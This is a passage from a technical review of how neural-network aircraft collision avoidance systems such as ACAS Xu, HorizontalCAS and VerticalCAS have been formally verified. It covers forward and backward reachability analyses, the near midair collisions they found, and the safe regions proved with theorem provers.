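Three different networks have run in three seconds. The ownship is only 102 ft to the left of its original line, but it has turned 7.5° and is moving away from that line faster.

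### From one encounter to a set

A simulation like this covers one starting point. Forward reachability covers all of them at once:

1. Divide the space of encounters into small boxes, called cells, and mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, use a verifier to find all the advisories that the network could give somewhere inside it.
3. Move the whole cell forward one second under each of those advisories, and mark every cell that the result touches.
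4. Repeat with the newly marked cells until one of them is an NMAC or the set stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no NMAC, the system is also safe at all later times, because another step would produce the same set.

The marked cells include every state the aircraft can reach, but also many they cannot. Suppose an intruder is 5,000 to 5,100 ft ahead and closing at 385 ft/s, and each cell is 100 ft long. A second later it is 4,615 to 4,715 ft away. That range touches two cells, so the set becomes 4,600 to 4,800 ft. After ten seconds the intruder is actually 1,150 to 1,250 ft away, but the set runs from 1,000 to 2,100 ft. With 10 ft cells the set would run from 1,100 to 1,300 ft, but this takes many more cells.

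The set also grows by branching. If a cell lies across the boundary between COC and weak left, the analysis follows both advisories from every point in the cell, even where the network could give only one. If the network chooses one of five advisories each second, there could be 5^20 sequences in 20 seconds, or about 95 trillion. The analysis keeps this manageable by merging all the paths that reach the same cell. But merging can join the start of one path to the end of another, producing an encounter that could never happen. So the method can prove a system safe, but an NMAC in the set doesn't prove it unsafe.

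*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the difficulty as a trade-off. Tools that analyse the network and the motion separately can handle larger networks, but they have to work across two representations. Putting both into one representation avoids this but rules out the fastest network verifiers.

### HorizontalCAS at one pair of speeds

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to HorizontalCAS in 2019, with the ownship at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. They trained its 40 networks on x and y instead of distance and angle, because bounds on the motion were much looser in polar coordinates.

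The analysis used 74.1 million cells, with the smallest ones near the ownship. Checking five advisories in every cell for every network took 14.8 billion queries. ReluVal completed them in 227 hours of processor time, about 18,000 a second.

The starting set contained every position and heading in the grid at τ = 80 seconds. Each later step added intruders arriving at the edge of sensor range. No NMAC was reachable, and the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 ft apart once vertical separation was lost. The set stopped changing 115 seconds after that point, so the result holds indefinitely.

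*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin et al., 2020) objects that this method checks the aircraft only once a second and could miss an NMAC in between. The method does have this gap, but it makes no difference here because the aircraft close at no more than 385 ft/s and are never more than half a second from a check, so they stay at least 850 ft apart throughout.

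The assumptions about flight matter more. The ownship makes strong turns at 3.5° per second, not 3°. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the turn rates vary slightly, a near midair collision became reachable. They then retrained the networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerting. The new networks tolerated an error of 0.2° per second in both aircraft's turn rates, but alerted more often.

The method also failed to prove safety when the two aircraft flew at the same speed. An intruder as fast and agile as the ownship could chase it, and even if the intruder flies straight, the extra states in the reachable set can have the same effect as a chase. This proof therefore does not cover the version of HorizontalCAS that Christensen and colleagues compressed, in which both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s.

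Another test concerned how late an encounter could begin. The proof still held if the ownship could fly straight for 24 seconds before the intruder might come within 2,000 ft, but not if it had only 20 seconds.

Sensor error was a bigger problem. To allow for position errors of up to 5% of the distance, Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged each cell before checking which advisories were possible. ReluVal took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed because many cells allowed both strong left and strong right whatever the previous advisory. The ownship could therefore keep reversing and never get out of the way. They suggested penalising reversals more heavily but did not test this.

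### VerticalCAS and slow pilots

Vertical motion is easier to analyse because the equations are linear. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) had already proved VerticalCAS safe against an intruder in level flight. The proof took 32.8 million Reluplex queries and 175 hours of processor time. In their later study, ReluVal completed 52.5 million queries in five and a half hours, about 50 times as many per hour.

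The later study also tested how precisely the pilot had to follow an advisory. With the nominal accelerations, the aircraft were at least 390 ft apart vertically when horizontal separation was lost. Safety still held when the acceleration could be off by up to 5 ft/s² in either direction, but the guaranteed vertical separation fell to 101 ft, one foot more than the limit, and the proof failed at 6 ft/s².

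To model a slow pilot, the analysis lets the pilot follow any advisory from the last three seconds, which makes an NMAC reachable. For example, the ownship may be just below the intruder when the system advises a descent, while the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder and the system reverses its advisory to a climb, but by then the pilot has begun the descent. The cycle can repeat until the aircraft meet. Limiting the system to one reversal was enough to prove again that no NMAC is reachable.

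Julian and Kochenderfer did not test pilot delay on HorizontalCAS, a significant omission because the ACAS Xu standard allows up to five seconds before an initial turn begins.

### Comparing the networks with their table

*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to 50 networks trained from an early ACAS sXu table. The ownship's speed was fixed at 186 ft/s and the intruder's at 142 ft/s. A grid of 6.86 million cells was too coarse for a conclusive result. With 34.6 million cells, the method proved a separation of 1,000 ft in about four hours per network.

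They also ran the same analysis on the original table, which guaranteed only 781 ft. The next results are for encounters that begin at the same altitude and at maximum range. The first column is the error allowed in both aircraft's turn rates.

| Turn-rate error | Guaranteed separation, table | Guaranteed separation, networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0°/s | 2,756 ft | 2,601 ft |
| 0.1°/s | 1,789 ft | 2,545 ft |
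| 0.2°/s | 1,778 ft | 2,438 ft |
| 0.3°/s | 541 ft | 993 ft |
| 0.4°/s | 485 ft | 922 ft |
| 0.5°/s | 460 ft | 820 ft |

Irfan and colleagues conclude that compression did not make the system less safe. The results support this, but they don't show that the networks are safer than the table. The reported distances are the minimum separations the method could guarantee, which can be smaller than the closest the aircraft would come, and the table may simply be harder to bound.

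The networks passed this test even though they were not always right in open-loop checks. On one network, the verifier could confirm the table's advisory in only 67% of the volume it sampled. Evidently a network can give some wrong advisories without causing an NMAC. However, the open-loop checks covered all speeds and the closed-loop proof covered only one pair of speeds, so some of the wrong advisories may occur at speeds the proof did not cover.

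### Ten encounters with the original networks

None of these studies used the 45 networks released with Reluplex. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) used some of them, but only the five for τ = 0. It covered ten encounters, including a head-on approach, two tail chases and several approaches from the side. Advisories came every two seconds instead of every second.

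Two tools, NNV and nnenum, represented the reachable states as star sets. With NNV, the ownship's starting position could vary by 100 ft in each direction. In one tail chase, only one coordinate could vary, because varying both made the sets keep splitting until the program ran out of memory. nnenum handled variations of 5,000 ft in one coordinate and 200 ft in the other. It splits a set whenever more than one advisory is possible, but the pieces soon become small enough that they rarely need splitting again.

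Both tools found all ten encounters safe. In the encounter called "right gaining", safety depended little on the networks, because with the published starting values the aircraft would pass about 4,500 ft apart even if neither turned. The journal version, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023), also uses ten closed-loop properties.

### Every approach at 8,000 feet

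Clavière and colleagues used the same five networks but tried to cover every direction of approach. Their encounters begin when an intruder crosses a circle 8,000 ft from the ownship. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. They divided the circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's heading into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 starting boxes.

From each box, they computed an enclosure of the motion that covers every instant, not just whole seconds. To limit branching, they kept at most five boxes at each step by merging the closest pairs that shared an advisory. If they could not prove a starting box safe, they cut it into eight and tried again, up to twice.

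After 12 days, the analysis had proved 90.3% of the starting set safe and left the rest undecided. Coverage was lowest, at around 75%, for intruders approaching from ahead and to one side. Clavière and colleagues take this as a sign that the system may be weakest there, but the low coverage could also mean that the bounds are loosest there.

A complete proof was impossible because an exactly head-on encounter ends in an NMAC whatever the network advises. In the model, the sensor range is short and an advisory takes effect one second after the reading it is based on. Even an immediate strong turn therefore leaves the aircraft only about 485 ft apart when they pass.

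### What the proofs cover

| Study | System | Fixed or restricted | Starting encounters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | one pair of speeds; exact turns | all positions and headings in the grid | safe |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | VerticalCAS | level intruder; bounded accelerations | all altitudes and climb rates in the grid | safe |
| Irfan and colleagues | ACAS sXu prototype | one pair of speeds; exact turns | all positions and headings in the grid | safe |
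| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | 5 of the 45 networks | same altitude; advisory every 2 s | ten chosen encounters | all safe |
| Clavière and colleagues | 5 of the 45 networks | same altitude; one pair of speeds | all approaches at 8,000 ft | 90.3% safe |

The first three studies cover whole grids, but none covers its system's full operating range. HorizontalCAS is designed for only one pair of speeds, but its proof assumes exact turns. The VerticalCAS grid stops at climb rates of 2,500 ft per minute, whereas the table goes up to 6,000. The ACAS sXu networks accept many speeds that their study did not cover. Forward analysis of the 45 networks has covered only chosen scenarios at a single altitude. Bak and Tran covered much more by working backward from collisions, and found encounters that the networks fail to resolve.

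### Collision avoidance in the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify controlled systems, includes the VerticalCAS networks from Julian and Kochenderfer's first study. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the tools CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach.

In this small problem, the intruder is 129 to 133 ft below the ownship, which is descending towards it, and the two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The aircraft must stay more than 100 ft apart vertically for ten seconds, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses from a short list at each step. The tools always used either the middle acceleration or the "worst", which brings the ownship closest to the intruder, so none of them considered all the choices.

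| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | holds | holds |
| 22.5 ft/s | holds | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

The tools gave the same result on every case they had in common, and none took more than 0.4 seconds. JuliaReach was run only with the middle acceleration. The case that holds in both columns is still not proved for every acceleration a pilot might choose, because the worst choice in one second may not be the worst over ten, since a different acceleration could lead the network to a different advisory.

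The violations don't contradict the earlier proof. They occur at least 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so they are not NMACs, and the system still has time to respond.

The entry also gives little evidence of how well current tools handle branching. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one advisory is possible, so it never has to follow two. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for switching between networks, and their developers wrote special code for this problem. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed the horizontal networks as a harder test, but the competition's 12 problems for 2026 do not include them.

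## Backward reachability and the collisions it found

Bak and Tran started from every state that counts as an NMAC and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether the 45 networks could let any encounter end in one.

### Working backwards

A backward search starts from far fewer positions than a forward search, because an NMAC happens within 500 ft of the ownship, whereas an encounter can begin anywhere on a circle with a radius of 60,760 ft. It can also handle branching better. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) illustrates this with a vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side. A forward set that encloses both routes also covers the obstacle between them, so it cannot show that the vehicle is safe. A backward set contains the states that lead to the obstacle, so the vehicle is safe if none of its starting states is in that set.

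Neural networks make backward analysis harder because many different inputs produce the same advisory, so the state that led to an advisory can't be determined from the advisory alone. The aircraft's earlier position can still be calculated from its motion. If the ownship has just spent a second in a strong right turn, its present state determines where it was a second ago. Bak and Tran therefore reverse the motion to find the earlier state, then run the network on that state to check that it would have advised the turn.

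This would still require checking infinitely many earlier states, so they round the positions, heading and speeds to a grid before the network receives them. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* had proposed this rounding for open-loop properties, so that a program could check them by running the network on every cell.

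The search works as follows:

1. Take a cell of collision states and the advisory that was in force during the last second.
2. Undo one second of flight under that advisory. If the aircraft are losing vertical separation, add one second to τ.
3. List the grid cells that the earlier states touch. For each cell, run the networks for all five possible previous advisories.
4. Keep only the combinations for which the network gives the advisory from step 2.
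5. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, an encounter can start there and end in a collision. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the remaining states.

If no states remain, no encounter can lead to that collision.

The last three seconds of one published collision show the process. Each row is one second earlier than the row above.

| ρ | θ | ψ | Previous advisory | Network's new advisory |
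|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 ft | −76.8° | 71.5° | strong right | – |
| 1,299 ft | −100.9° | 68.5° | weak right | strong right |
| 2,359 ft | −104.6° | 67.0° | weak right | weak right |
| 3,418 ft | −107.0° | 65.5° | strong right | weak right |

The ownship reached the collision in a strong right turn. Undoing one second of that turn puts the intruder 1,299 ft away. In that state, the network for a previous advisory of weak right does advise a strong right, so the search keeps the state and next undoes a second of weak right. After 61 steps, it reaches an encounter that begins with the intruder 61,462 ft away.

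### Counting the collision states

For the first search, Bak and Tran used cells of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°.

| Quantity | Range | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | circle with a radius of 500 ft | 4 |
| Ownship speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 11 |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| Ownship heading relative to the intruder's | 360° | 240 |
| Previous advisory | five advisories | 5 |
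| Vertical motion | τ stays at zero, or falls by one each second | 2 |

The total is 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 starting cells. The backward search from each cell is independent of the others, and Bak and Tran ran the searches on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

A heading cell width of 1.5° is convenient because a weak turn changes the heading by exactly one cell each second and a strong turn by two. The speeds never change, so only the position can spread across several cells.

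### What the theorems guarantee

Bak and Tran prove that the method is sound for the rounded system. If the search finds no path from any starting cell, the networks with rounded inputs never cause a collision under the assumed flight model. To prove this, they suppose that such a collision exists. The path to it must end in one of the starting cells, and every earlier state on the path must pass the check in step 4, so the search would have followed the path back to its beginning.

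Like the forward proof for HorizontalCAS, the theorem covers only whole seconds. The uncovered time between them matters more here because the speeds are higher. Aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft circle in half a second.

When the search finds a path, Bak and Tran pick a starting point on it and simulate the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft collide, they have a real counterexample. If not, they halve one of the grid sizes and search again. The completeness theorem states that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one.

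The argument is most useful when all encounters sufficiently similar to a collision receive the same advisories and also end in an NMAC. A fine enough grid will then have a cell that contains only such collisions. For an isolated collision, the process is certain to end only because computers store numbers with finite precision, and it could take impractically long.

A counterexample is therefore a collision that the original networks cause, but a proof covers only the networks with rounded inputs. Rounding might, for example, make a turn begin slightly earlier and prevent a collision that would happen with the original networks.

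### Four collisions

Bak and Tran tried to prove the system safe over its full range, but their search usually found a collision in under a minute. The original networks also led to collisions, even though the paper assumed ideal sensors and flight.

| Case | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Initial distance and direction | Distance at first turn | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow ownship | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 62,001 ft, 63° to the left | 59,661 ft | 309 ft after 58 s |
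| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61,462 ft, 165° to the left | 54,540 ft | 254 ft after 61 s |
| Fast ownship | 964.1 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 61,019 ft, 46° to the left | 53,264 ft | 498.5 ft after 75 s |
| Angle wrap | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 60,960 ft, 43° to the right | 35,437 ft | 471 ft after 157 s |

In the fast-ownship case, the aircraft start at different altitudes and lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. In the other three cases, they are at the same altitude throughout.

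**Slow ownship.** The network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can start earlier, or adding an advisory not to turn. A longer range may not be necessary. With the published starting values, a strong left turn that began when the intruder came within range and continued until it had passed would have kept the ownship more than 4,400 ft from the intruder's path.

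In the tail-chase case, the intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from its path. If the ownship flew straight, the aircraft would pass about 4,250 ft apart. Instead, the networks turn it right by 88°, back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran find this case particularly concerning because the system creates the collision. A risk ratio can hide such cases, since a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few still gets a good score.

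**Fast ownship.** This encounter is only 1.5 ft inside the limit for an NMAC. Bak and Tran judge from a plot of the flight paths that ending the right turn a few seconds earlier would have prevented it. But the networks' command to turn was probably a mistake. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed 4,700 ft apart after 39 seconds, while still vertically separated. By the time they lost vertical separation, they would have been about 56,000 ft apart. The long right turn brought the ownship onto nearly the same course as the intruder and kept the two close together.

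**Angle wrap.** These aircraft start on a collision course, so the ownship needs to turn. It makes a weak left turn for 86 seconds, until the intruder is directly behind it. The intruder's angle then changes from −179.3° to 179.4°. The real change is only 1.3°, but the two values are at opposite ends of the network's input range. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and the aircraft collide 16 seconds later. Bak and Tran consider the input jump the likely cause. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, the aircraft would have passed nearly 700 ft apart.

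### Proofs for a limited range of speeds

Many of the collisions involve a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the speeds. With the ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed in the networks' range. They used cells of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5°, which gave 3.7 million starting cases. The proof took about 32 minutes, and no single case took longer than 63 seconds.

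The proof fails just below that range, at ownship speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s. At those speeds, the rounded system was safe when both aircraft flew at the same altitude but not when their altitudes were changing. Refining the grid led to the collision at 964.1 ft/s. The angle-wrap case shows that restricting the intruder to low speeds instead did not make the system safe.

Bak and Tran also tried the single pair of speeds from Julian and Kochenderfer's HorizontalCAS proof. They proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe at those speeds in 60.6 seconds. The forward method had taken 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's computer had 128 virtual processors, so the backward proof may have used up to about two hours of processor time. That is still about a hundredth of the forward method's time, even though the ACAS Xu networks are larger. However, the forward proof applies to the HorizontalCAS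 networks without rounding.

An aircraft could also carry the rounded version, which would behave like a large lookup table. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, although the advisories would be slightly worse. The method needs only the networks' outputs, so it would also work with larger networks or other kinds of machine learning. But it depends on having few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of grid cells.

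### How often random simulation finds a collision

To compare their method with simulation, Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million random encounters a hundred times, first with both aircraft at the same altitude and then with changing altitudes. They chose initial angles and speeds uniformly from the full operating range and used the same ideal assumptions as in the search.

| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
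|---|---|---|
| Simulations in total | 150 million | 150 million |
| Average collisions per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Collisions are rarer when altitudes change because the aircraft must also be close horizontally at the moment they lose vertical separation. Only about seven encounters in the second set ended in a collision.

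In the collisions at the same altitude, the ownship's speed averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder's averaged 998 ft/s. The paper gives 927.6 ft/s as the slowest intruder speed and 147.5 ft/s as the standard deviation, but these figures are inconsistent because speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 ft/s with an average of 998 ft/s could not vary that much.

The networks prevented more than 99% of the collisions in these simulations. From about 62,000 ft away, the 1,000 ft circle around the ownship takes up 0.92° of the 360° of possible directions. If neither aircraft ever turned, about one random encounter in 390 would end in an NMAC, or about 3,900 in 1.5 million. The networks reduced this to 17. The percentage is a poor guide to real traffic, in which some speeds and directions are more likely than others.

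### A closed-loop benchmark

Sheikhi and Bak's 2023 benchmark has eight problems of increasing difficulty, T1 to T8. All begin with the intruder just outside the networks' range, and each lets different quantities vary. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random simulations of each problem with both aircraft at the same altitude and another million with τ starting above 25 seconds. The results are given here in collisions per million. The paper's caption and column headings disagree about the units, but its figures only make sense as percentages, because otherwise the smallest would mean less than one collision in a million runs.

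| Problem | What varies | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | intruder's position | 2,333 | 0 |
| T2 | both speeds | 5,963 | 0 |
| T3 | intruder's heading | 2,258 | 0 |
| T4 | intruder's position and heading | 687 | 3 |
| T5 | intruder's position and speed | 258 | 5 |
| T6 | both speeds and intruder's heading | 22 | 0 |
| T7 | intruder's position and both speeds | 4 | 0 |
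| T8 | all of these | 8 | 0 |

T1 fixes the ownship's speed at 111 ft/s and the intruder's at 1,019 ft/s. If the ownship never turned, about 2,600 encounters per million would end in an NMAC, so the networks prevent few, if any, collisions at these speeds. In T8, which covers all speeds, they prevent nearly all collisions.

Sheikhi and Bak believe verifying T8 is beyond current tools. With both aircraft at the same altitude, however, all eight problems have known collisions, so no sound tool could prove any of them safe. T8 is also unsafe when altitudes change, because it includes the fast-ownship encounter, although a million random simulations produced no collision. Tools can still search for counterexamples more efficiently or prove safety for smaller sets of encounters.

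The proposed variants are more demanding. One adds position errors of 100 ft, another lets the turn rates vary by up to 0.2° per second, and a third delays each advisory by up to a quarter of a second. A fourth replaces the simple flight model with a detailed simulation of an F-16. Sheikhi and Bak also tested intruders that turn constantly. In T8, this raised the collision rate from 8 per million to between 411 and 599, depending on the turn.

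Few later studies have used the benchmark. *Coverage Explorer* (2023) used the version with the simple flight model to compare ways of generating test cases, which can find collisions but cannot prove that none exist. The benchmark was not among the 2025 ARCH-COMP problems listed in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). *Closing the Loop* takes its nine test problems from that list, so its recent verifier has not been tried on the horizontal networks either.

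*CAREER* (Bak, 2024) describes a separate project, begun in August 2023, to verify controllers with few inputs by rounding the inputs and running the network on large batches of the rounded values. The project also plans to represent irregular sets of states with a type of decision diagram.

### Would the lookup table avoid these collisions?

In all four published cases from Bak and Tran's analysis, the ownship could have escaped using the advisories available to it. In two of them, it only had to keep flying straight. A fast intruder that keeps turning towards a slow ownship will eventually catch it, whatever system the ownship uses, but the intruders in this analysis fly straight. The difference in speed therefore doesn't excuse these failures, though it does make the ownship's choice of turn more important.

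Bak and Tran tested only the networks, and the original table is not public, so it is unknown whether the table would have chosen better. Julian and colleagues found that the networks performed about as well as the table in simulation, but the two could perform similarly on average and still fail in different encounters.

The angle-wrap collision looks most like a network error. A table can store the same scores at −180° and 180°, which describe the same direction, but a network has to learn that the two ends of its input range match. The networks also reversed direction more often than the table in the earlier simulations. However, the intruder does move from one side of the ownship's tail to the other when the angle wraps, so the table might also reverse the turn.

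The table could also be at fault in the other cases. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that earlier researchers had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe, so a network that copied its table perfectly could still cause collisions.

Newer table-based systems can also let aircraft come too close, although the available evidence concerns a different situation. In *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems*, Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) tested ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, because they had no authorised copy of ACAS Xu. They simulated 122,416 arrangements of four aircraft that all had to avoid one another and then return to their routes. With the system's standard priority rules, at least two aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other in 4.1% of the arrangements. That distance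 is four times the NMAC limit, and avoiding several turning aircraft is much harder than avoiding one that flies straight.

Bak and Tran gave their paper a more cautious title when they published it. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) cites the preprint as "Closed-loop acas xu nncs is unsafe", where NNCS stands for neural network control system. The published title attributes the danger to the neural network compression of an early prototype. Running the four encounters through the tables of the finished standard would show whether the current logic prevents those collisions. That test would not show whether the original collisions came from the early table or from its compression, because the tables have changed since then.

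## Checking advisories against regions proved safe

Forward and backward reachability both follow the aircraft from one second to the next. In a third approach, researchers reason about the aircraft's motion once, in advance. For each advisory, they work out the states in which the ownship can safely follow it for all later time, and prove the result. A verifier then checks that the network never issues the advisory in any other state, which replaces a closed-loop question with a set of open-loop ones.

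The studies described here concern vertical advisories in ACAS Xa and VerticalCAS, not the 45 networks.

### A safe region for a climb

Suppose the ownship is in level flight when the system advises a climb of at least 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft/s. The usual model has the pilot accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 ft/s², until the aircraft reaches that rate. If the ownship starts with vertical speed v, accelerates at a and has a target of w, its height gain after t seconds is at least

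- vt + at²/2, for t up to (w − v)/a;
- wt − (w − v)²/(2a), after that.

With v = 0, the acceleration lasts 3.1 seconds and lifts the ownship 39 ft. From then on, its minimum height is 25t − 39.

The advisory sets no upper limit on the climb, so the ownship could be anywhere above this path. An intruder is certain to be safe only if it stays more than 100 ft below the path whenever the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally. For an intruder in level flight, the vertical gap is smallest at the first such moment, because the ownship only gets higher afterwards.

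| Time until loss of horizontal separation | Ownship's minimum height gain | The intruder must be lower than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 16 ft | 84 ft below the ownship's present altitude |
| 5 s | 86 ft | 14 ft below |
| 10 s | 211 ft | 111 ft above |
| 20 s | 461 ft | 361 ft above |

If the ownship is descending at first, it sinks further before it climbs, and the boundary needs extra pieces. The boundary then also depends on the closing speed, which determines how long the aircraft stay within 500 ft of each other.

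### Proving the region correct

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved regions of this kind correct with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. In their model, the system either keeps its advisory or picks a new one whose safe region contains the current state. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration that complies, the aircraft fly on, and the loop repeats any number of times. They proved that no NMAC occurs in any run that starts in a safe region. Speeds, accelerations and the NMAC distances remain symbols in the proof, so the theorem still applies when engineers change the table.

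Another theorem reduces the encounter from three dimensions to two. Both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, so the intruder moves along a straight line relative to the ownship. If that line passes more than 500 ft from the ownship, an NMAC is impossible. If it passes 300 ft away, for example, it crosses the 500 ft circle around the ownship along an 800 ft chord, and the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a radius of 400 ft.

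The team wrote each region in two forms. One requires the intruder to be clear of the ownship at every future moment, which suits a proof but is slow to evaluate. The other describes the boundary as a series of parabolas and straight lines, which a computer can check with a little arithmetic. The team proved the two equivalent in KeYmaera X, but transferring the safety theorem from one to the other took over 200 proof commands. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) cut this to 16 with a method that requires a new proof only for the changed part of the model.

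Further versions allow for a pilot who responds slowly and may accelerate in the wrong direction first. These versions treat COC as safe if some advisory issued a second later would still be safe.

### Comparing the regions with the ACAS Xa table

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked all 648.6 billion grid points of a development version of the ACAS Xa tables. They counted a point as a counterexample if it was outside the safe region for the table's advisory but inside the safe region for another advisory. With a three-second pilot delay, 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples.

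The other 97.7% includes states in which no advisory was provably safe, so it is not a safety rate. The 2016 paper found about 15 billion counterexamples among just the points where the previous advisory was COC, or about 8% of those 196 billion points. Neither percentage reflects real traffic, since the grid is finer where encounters are more dangerous. The checks also left out the states between grid points, where ACAS Xa interpolates.

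In some counterexamples, the advisory itself leads to the NMAC. In one, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute towards an intruder 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft above, which is descending at the same rate. If neither changed course, the ownship would pass about 1,000 ft above the intruder. But the table issues a "do not climb" advisory. The ownship levels off after gaining about 155 ft, and the intruder descends to within 70 ft of its altitude as they pass. The developers traced the fault largely to the table's poor estimates of horizontal timing and began to improve them.

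### Advisories that a later one can correct

The ACAS X engineers considered many of the other counterexamples false alarms. The system often begins with a mild advisory to avoid disturbing pilots and strengthens it only if necessary. A test that assumes the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely will flag this strategy as unsafe.

Suppose the intruder in the climb example is flying level, 150 ft above the ownship and ten seconds from losing horizontal separation. A climb of 1,500 ft per minute guarantees a height of only 211 ft by then, 61 ft above the intruder, so the advisory is outside its safe region and unsafe to follow indefinitely. The system can still correct it by strengthening it to 2,500 ft per minute after one second. If the pilot responds at once by accelerating upward at a third of gravity, the ownship will be at least 326 ft up at the ten-second mark and clear the intruder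 by at least 176 ft.

Jeannin and colleagues call such advisories "safeable". To test whether an advisory is safeable, they compute the lowest and highest paths the ownship could take before the next advisory. They then check whether the strongest climb from the low path, or the strongest descent from the high path, would be safe forever (for an initial descent, the roles are reversed). This condition is stricter than necessary because it fixes the direction of the correction before the ownship's path is known.

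Far fewer table entries fail this test, between 32 and 899 million of the 648 billion, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The failures are more worrying, though. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 1,500 ft away and 300 ft above the ownship, and the table advises the ownship to maintain its descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and can act on a second advisory only after seven, neither a stronger descent nor a reversal is certain to prevent an NMAC. Advising "do not descend" immediately would have left the ownship a safe option.

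The theorem for correctable advisories rules out an NMAC as long as every advisory passes the test, but the team did not prove that the system will always have another passing advisory to issue.

### Making the regions linear for Reluplex

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) applies the correctable condition to the nine VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 nodes. For each advisory, the verifier searches for a state in which the network issues that advisory, the advisory is not correctable, and another advisory is correctable.

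Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, whereas the boundaries contain squares and products. The team made them linear in three steps:

1. They divided the ownship's climb rate into 100 ranges, each 2 ft/s wide, and used the worst rate in each range to draw the boundary.
2. They replaced each curve with straight segments, placed so that the unsafe area could only grow.
3. They cut the area into slices, each with a range of τ (here, the time to loss of horizontal separation), one straight line below and one above.

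In the climb example, the minimum height gain after t seconds is 4t² ft for the first two seconds. Over that interval, the tangent at t = 1, which is 8t − 4, is never above the curve and at most 4 ft below it. Using the tangent instead of the curve treats a few safe states as unsafe but misses no unsafe ones.

The networks do not take closing speed as an input, so the team also had to assume the aircraft might stay within 500 ft of each other indefinitely.

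This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours to run on nine threads. Reluplex found an unsafe advisory in 3,957 of them, or 9.4%. About two-thirds of these advisories were COC. The straight segments seem to have had little effect. In a separate test, the number of counterexamples was the same for every segment length in one version of the paper and changed only slightly in another.

Many of the other counterexamples arise because the network must switch advisories at an exact point, which no approximation could be expected to do. In some encounters, the ownship must descend if the intruder is slightly higher and climb if it is slightly lower. The unsafe regions for the two advisories meet at a point, so a tiny error in where the network switches counts as a violation, even if the network otherwise matches its table. Julian and colleagues propose checking only states in which at least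 two advisories are correctable, which would give the network some room to switch. This would remove unreasonable failures, but it would also skip the states where only one advisory can still prevent a collision.

### Turning a proof into a network query

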